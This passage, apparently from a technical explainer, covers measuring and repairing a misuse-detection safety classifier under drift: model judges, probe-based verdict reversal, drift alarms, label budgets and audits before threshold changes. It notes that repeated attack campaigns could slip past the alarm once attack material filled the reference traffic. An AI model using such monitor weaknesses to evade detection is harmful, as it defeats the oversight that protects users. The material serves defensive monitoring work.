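The method may not be worth using for the overall false-positive rate, since 200 human labels alone measure that rate to within about 3%. It would help more if the developer wanted separate rates for groups such as biologists or speakers of a particular language and had only a few human labels for each.

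A judge helps less with measuring misses. Suppose a million exchanges include 100 that are misuse, and the classifier flags 80 of them and misses 20. A judge reads all the unflagged exchanges, finds 16 of the 20 and wrongly suspects 1,000 benign ones. People can check those 1,016 and confirm the 16, whereas a random sample of the same size would probably contain none of the 20. But estimating how many misses the judge overlooked, four in this case, requires a random sample of the remaining unflagged exchanges. A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none of the four, and finding even one would raise the estimate by about 1,000. In practice, the developer learns that recall is at most 80 out of 96, or 83%, when it is really 80%.

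### Auditing before a change takes effect

An alarm doesn't have to move the threshold directly. It can trigger a request for labels, and those labels can decide whether a proposed change takes effect. *Regime-Conditional Verification* describes such a system for correcting a safety classifier's verdicts:

1. Two probes read the classifier's internal activations. One estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. The system reverses verdicts that are probably wrong.
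2. An alarm goes off when doubtful verdicts become more common than they were in traffic without drift.
3. The developer labels 300 recent items, and the system retrains the probes on them.
4. Another 300 labelled items test the result. The change takes effect only if recall is no more than 5 percentage points below its old level and the false-positive rate no more than 5 points above.
5. If the change fails, the developer labels more items, up to 1,200 for retraining. If it still fails, the developer fine-tunes the classifier itself.

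The researchers tested the alarm on ten of the steadily growing campaigns described earlier, ten times each. Each campaign drew on a category of harm that the probes hadn't been trained on, and took 19,000 items to reach its cap of 30% of traffic. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5% of traffic, after about 420 of the campaign's items had arrived. In the first example here, 0.01% of exchanges were misuse, so a campaign would have to grow to more than a thousand times that level before this alarm went off.

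The alarm also went off on 14 of 90 streams without a campaign. A simpler alarm based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of the classifier's scores also detected all 100 campaigns. Its median detection was slightly later, at a share of 13.4%, but it gave no false alarms. A false alarm does less harm when it leads to an audit than when it moves the threshold, though it still takes reviewers' time.

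In a separate test of repairs, 79 of 100 cases passed within the label budget. The median number of labels used was 600, and the maximum was 1,500. Only 44 of the 79 accepted changes improved recall, while 27 left it the same and 8 reduced it by an amount within the tolerance. The audit may therefore be useful partly because it confirms that the system still meets its standard.

After each accepted repair, the system added the campaign to its reference traffic so that the same material wouldn't set off the alarm again. But in two of five sequences of repeated campaigns, a later campaign raised no alarm. In the longest sequence, more than half of the reference traffic was attack material by then. Without an alarm there was no audit, so there were no labels to show whether the missed campaigns did any harm. Keeping the original reference traffic as a second comparison might prevent these misses.

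The 5-point tolerance is far too loose for a misuse classifier, because it would allow the false-positive rate to rise from 0.05% to 5%. A stricter test is possible without more labels. The developer could run the proposed threshold on 115,000 recent exchanges without acting on the results, and reviewers could label only the exchanges it flags. At 10 million exchanges a day, collecting that many takes about 17 minutes, and one person could assign 55 labels in about an hour at a minute each. If benign scores jumped by half a standard deviation, the old threshold would produce roughly 900 extra false positives in an hour and about 150,000 in a week.

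Checking recall is harder. One 300-label test in the study contained only 47 unsafe items, so each miss lowered measured recall by about 2 percentage points. As with a loop on misses, the developer would need a separate collection of known unsafe cases.

A drift-to-action controller chooses among several responses to an alarm. For a misuse classifier, reviewers could begin by reading 20 flags, and the threshold wouldn't change until they had finished. If nearly all the flags were benign, the developer would test a higher threshold. If most were misuse, the developer would keep the threshold and investigators would look for a misuse campaign. If no threshold could meet both the false-positive target and the recall requirement, the classifier would need retraining.

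### Matching the method to the drift

The label costs below assume a 0.05% false-positive target and the traffic in the examples, except where the table says otherwise.

| Method | Drift it can handle | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrating once with a margin | None, unless the developer repeats it | About 55 each time, if reviewers work down from the highest score |
| Alarm on the score distribution | Detects broad changes in scores, but not their cause or small changes in the tail | None |
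| Reweighting old labels | A new mix of familiar kinds of traffic, under the same policy | None after the alarm, but perhaps 30,000 beforehand |
| Confidence bound on misses | Changes in benign traffic or prevalence; new kinds of misuse require a restart | All traffic at first, then every flag and a fifth of the rest, as in the study |
| Model judge corrected by people | Changes in benign traffic, prevalence or the judge's own errors, but it only measures the rate | About 200 random flags per estimate |
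| Audit before each change | Any drift that sets off the alarm | About 75 to check false positives; a median of 600 in the study, which also checked recall |
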